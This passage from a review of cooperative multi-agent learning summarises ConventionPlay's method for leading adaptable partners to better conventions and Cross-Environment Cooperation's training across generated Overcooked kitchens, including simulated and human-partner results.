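Even a cooperator that recognized every partner's convention perfectly would learn only to follow it, because the partners in most populations never adapt. New partners may be able to follow several conventions and may not start with the best one, and a cooperator that only follows would not lead them to a better one.

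*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two people who share more than one language. One of them might try several languages to see which works best for both. A cooperator trained with partners who each speak only one language has no reason to learn this.

A simple example shows why. Suppose ten rounds remain in a game where matching on convention X earns 1 point per round and matching on Y earns 0.5. The partner is using Y. A cooperator that follows will earn 5 points. If it tries X instead, it earns nothing in the first round. An adaptable partner then switches to X, for a total of 9 points. With a partner that knows only Y, the cooperator goes back to Y and earns 4.5. If a share q of partners can adapt, trying X is better on average when

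9q + 4.5(1 − q) > 5

or when q is more than 1/9. In a population of fixed partners, q is 0, so training teaches the cooperator never to try. Adding more fixed partners with other conventions would not change this.

*ConventionPlay* addresses the problem in three stages:

1. It trains partners that each follow a fixed convention.
2. It trains several followers, each with only some of those partners. A follower's partners all score below a chosen ceiling, so some followers never learn the most valuable conventions.
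3. It trains the final cooperator with both the fixed partners and the followers.

The followers must be limited to different sets of conventions. If every follower could follow every convention, the cooperator could always use the best one and the partner would follow it. Because the sets differ, the cooperator has to find out which conventions each partner can follow.

The method also defines a convention by how well policies play together. When two policies in the same convention play together, their score must be no more than a small margin ε below what the weaker one scores with a copy of itself. For policies in different conventions, the gap must be at least a larger margin δ. In the earlier kitchen example, pairs A and B would share a convention if ε were 20 points, while C would belong to another.

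Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in a repeated matching game and in a game where two agents must meet at a landmark. They measured the cooperator's score with each partner as a fraction of the best score achievable with that partner. Their cooperator coordinated more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, particularly when some conventions were worth more than others.

These games have few conventions, and a failed attempt does little harm. But in Overcooked, two cooks who try different plans can fill the pots with the wrong ingredients. The adaptable test partners also had the same kind of training as the followers, though with different fixed policies, so the tests cannot show whether people would notice or welcome the cooperator's attempts to lead.

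### Varying the kitchen instead of the partners

If much of the benefit of a population comes from practice in unfamiliar situations, a cooperator might get that practice without varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tests this by training agents in ordinary self-play across a huge number of kitchens. A program makes each kitchen by taking the wall layout of one of the five standard kitchens, moving the equipment and sometimes rotating the result. It can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

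The first experiment used a small game in which two agents must enter different goal squares. With fixed positions, agents from separate self-play runs often failed together because they had settled on different squares. Fictitious Co-Play did better with unfamiliar partners, but not when the positions varied. Agents trained with random positions had never seen the original fixed layout, yet they reached 0.931 of the maximum reward on it with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfectly adaptable pair.

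Every method trained for 3 billion steps in Overcooked. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, Cross-Environment Cooperation agents scored higher with partners from other runs than agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, even though only the other agents had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. Another 100 million steps of self-play in a single standard kitchen raised the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents' scores there but lowered their scores in unfamiliar kitchens.

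High scores between separate runs could mean only that all the runs had learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. The researchers therefore also paired the new agents with agents trained by other algorithms, and the new agents still did well. But varying the environment does not always help, as Zhang and colleagues' foraging game showed. Moving the equipment is most likely to help when it makes a fixed routine fail and forces each agent to respond to where its partner is. This kind of variation would not help a Hanabi player work out what an unfamiliar partner means by a red hint.

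The researchers then recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. People scored significantly higher with Cross-Environment Cooperation agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents (p < 0.001), even though only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in those kitchens. They scored highest with E3T, a form of self-play that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. The two best methods, E3T and Cross-Environment Cooperation, did not use a partner population.

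People's preferences did not match their scores. They rated the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents as the most adaptable, the most enjoyable and the least frustrating, and bumped into them least often. People rated the version with extra training in the test kitchen significantly better than E3T (p < 0.01). The researchers suggest that the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents lost points by adapting to people who played badly, while E3T focused on the score.
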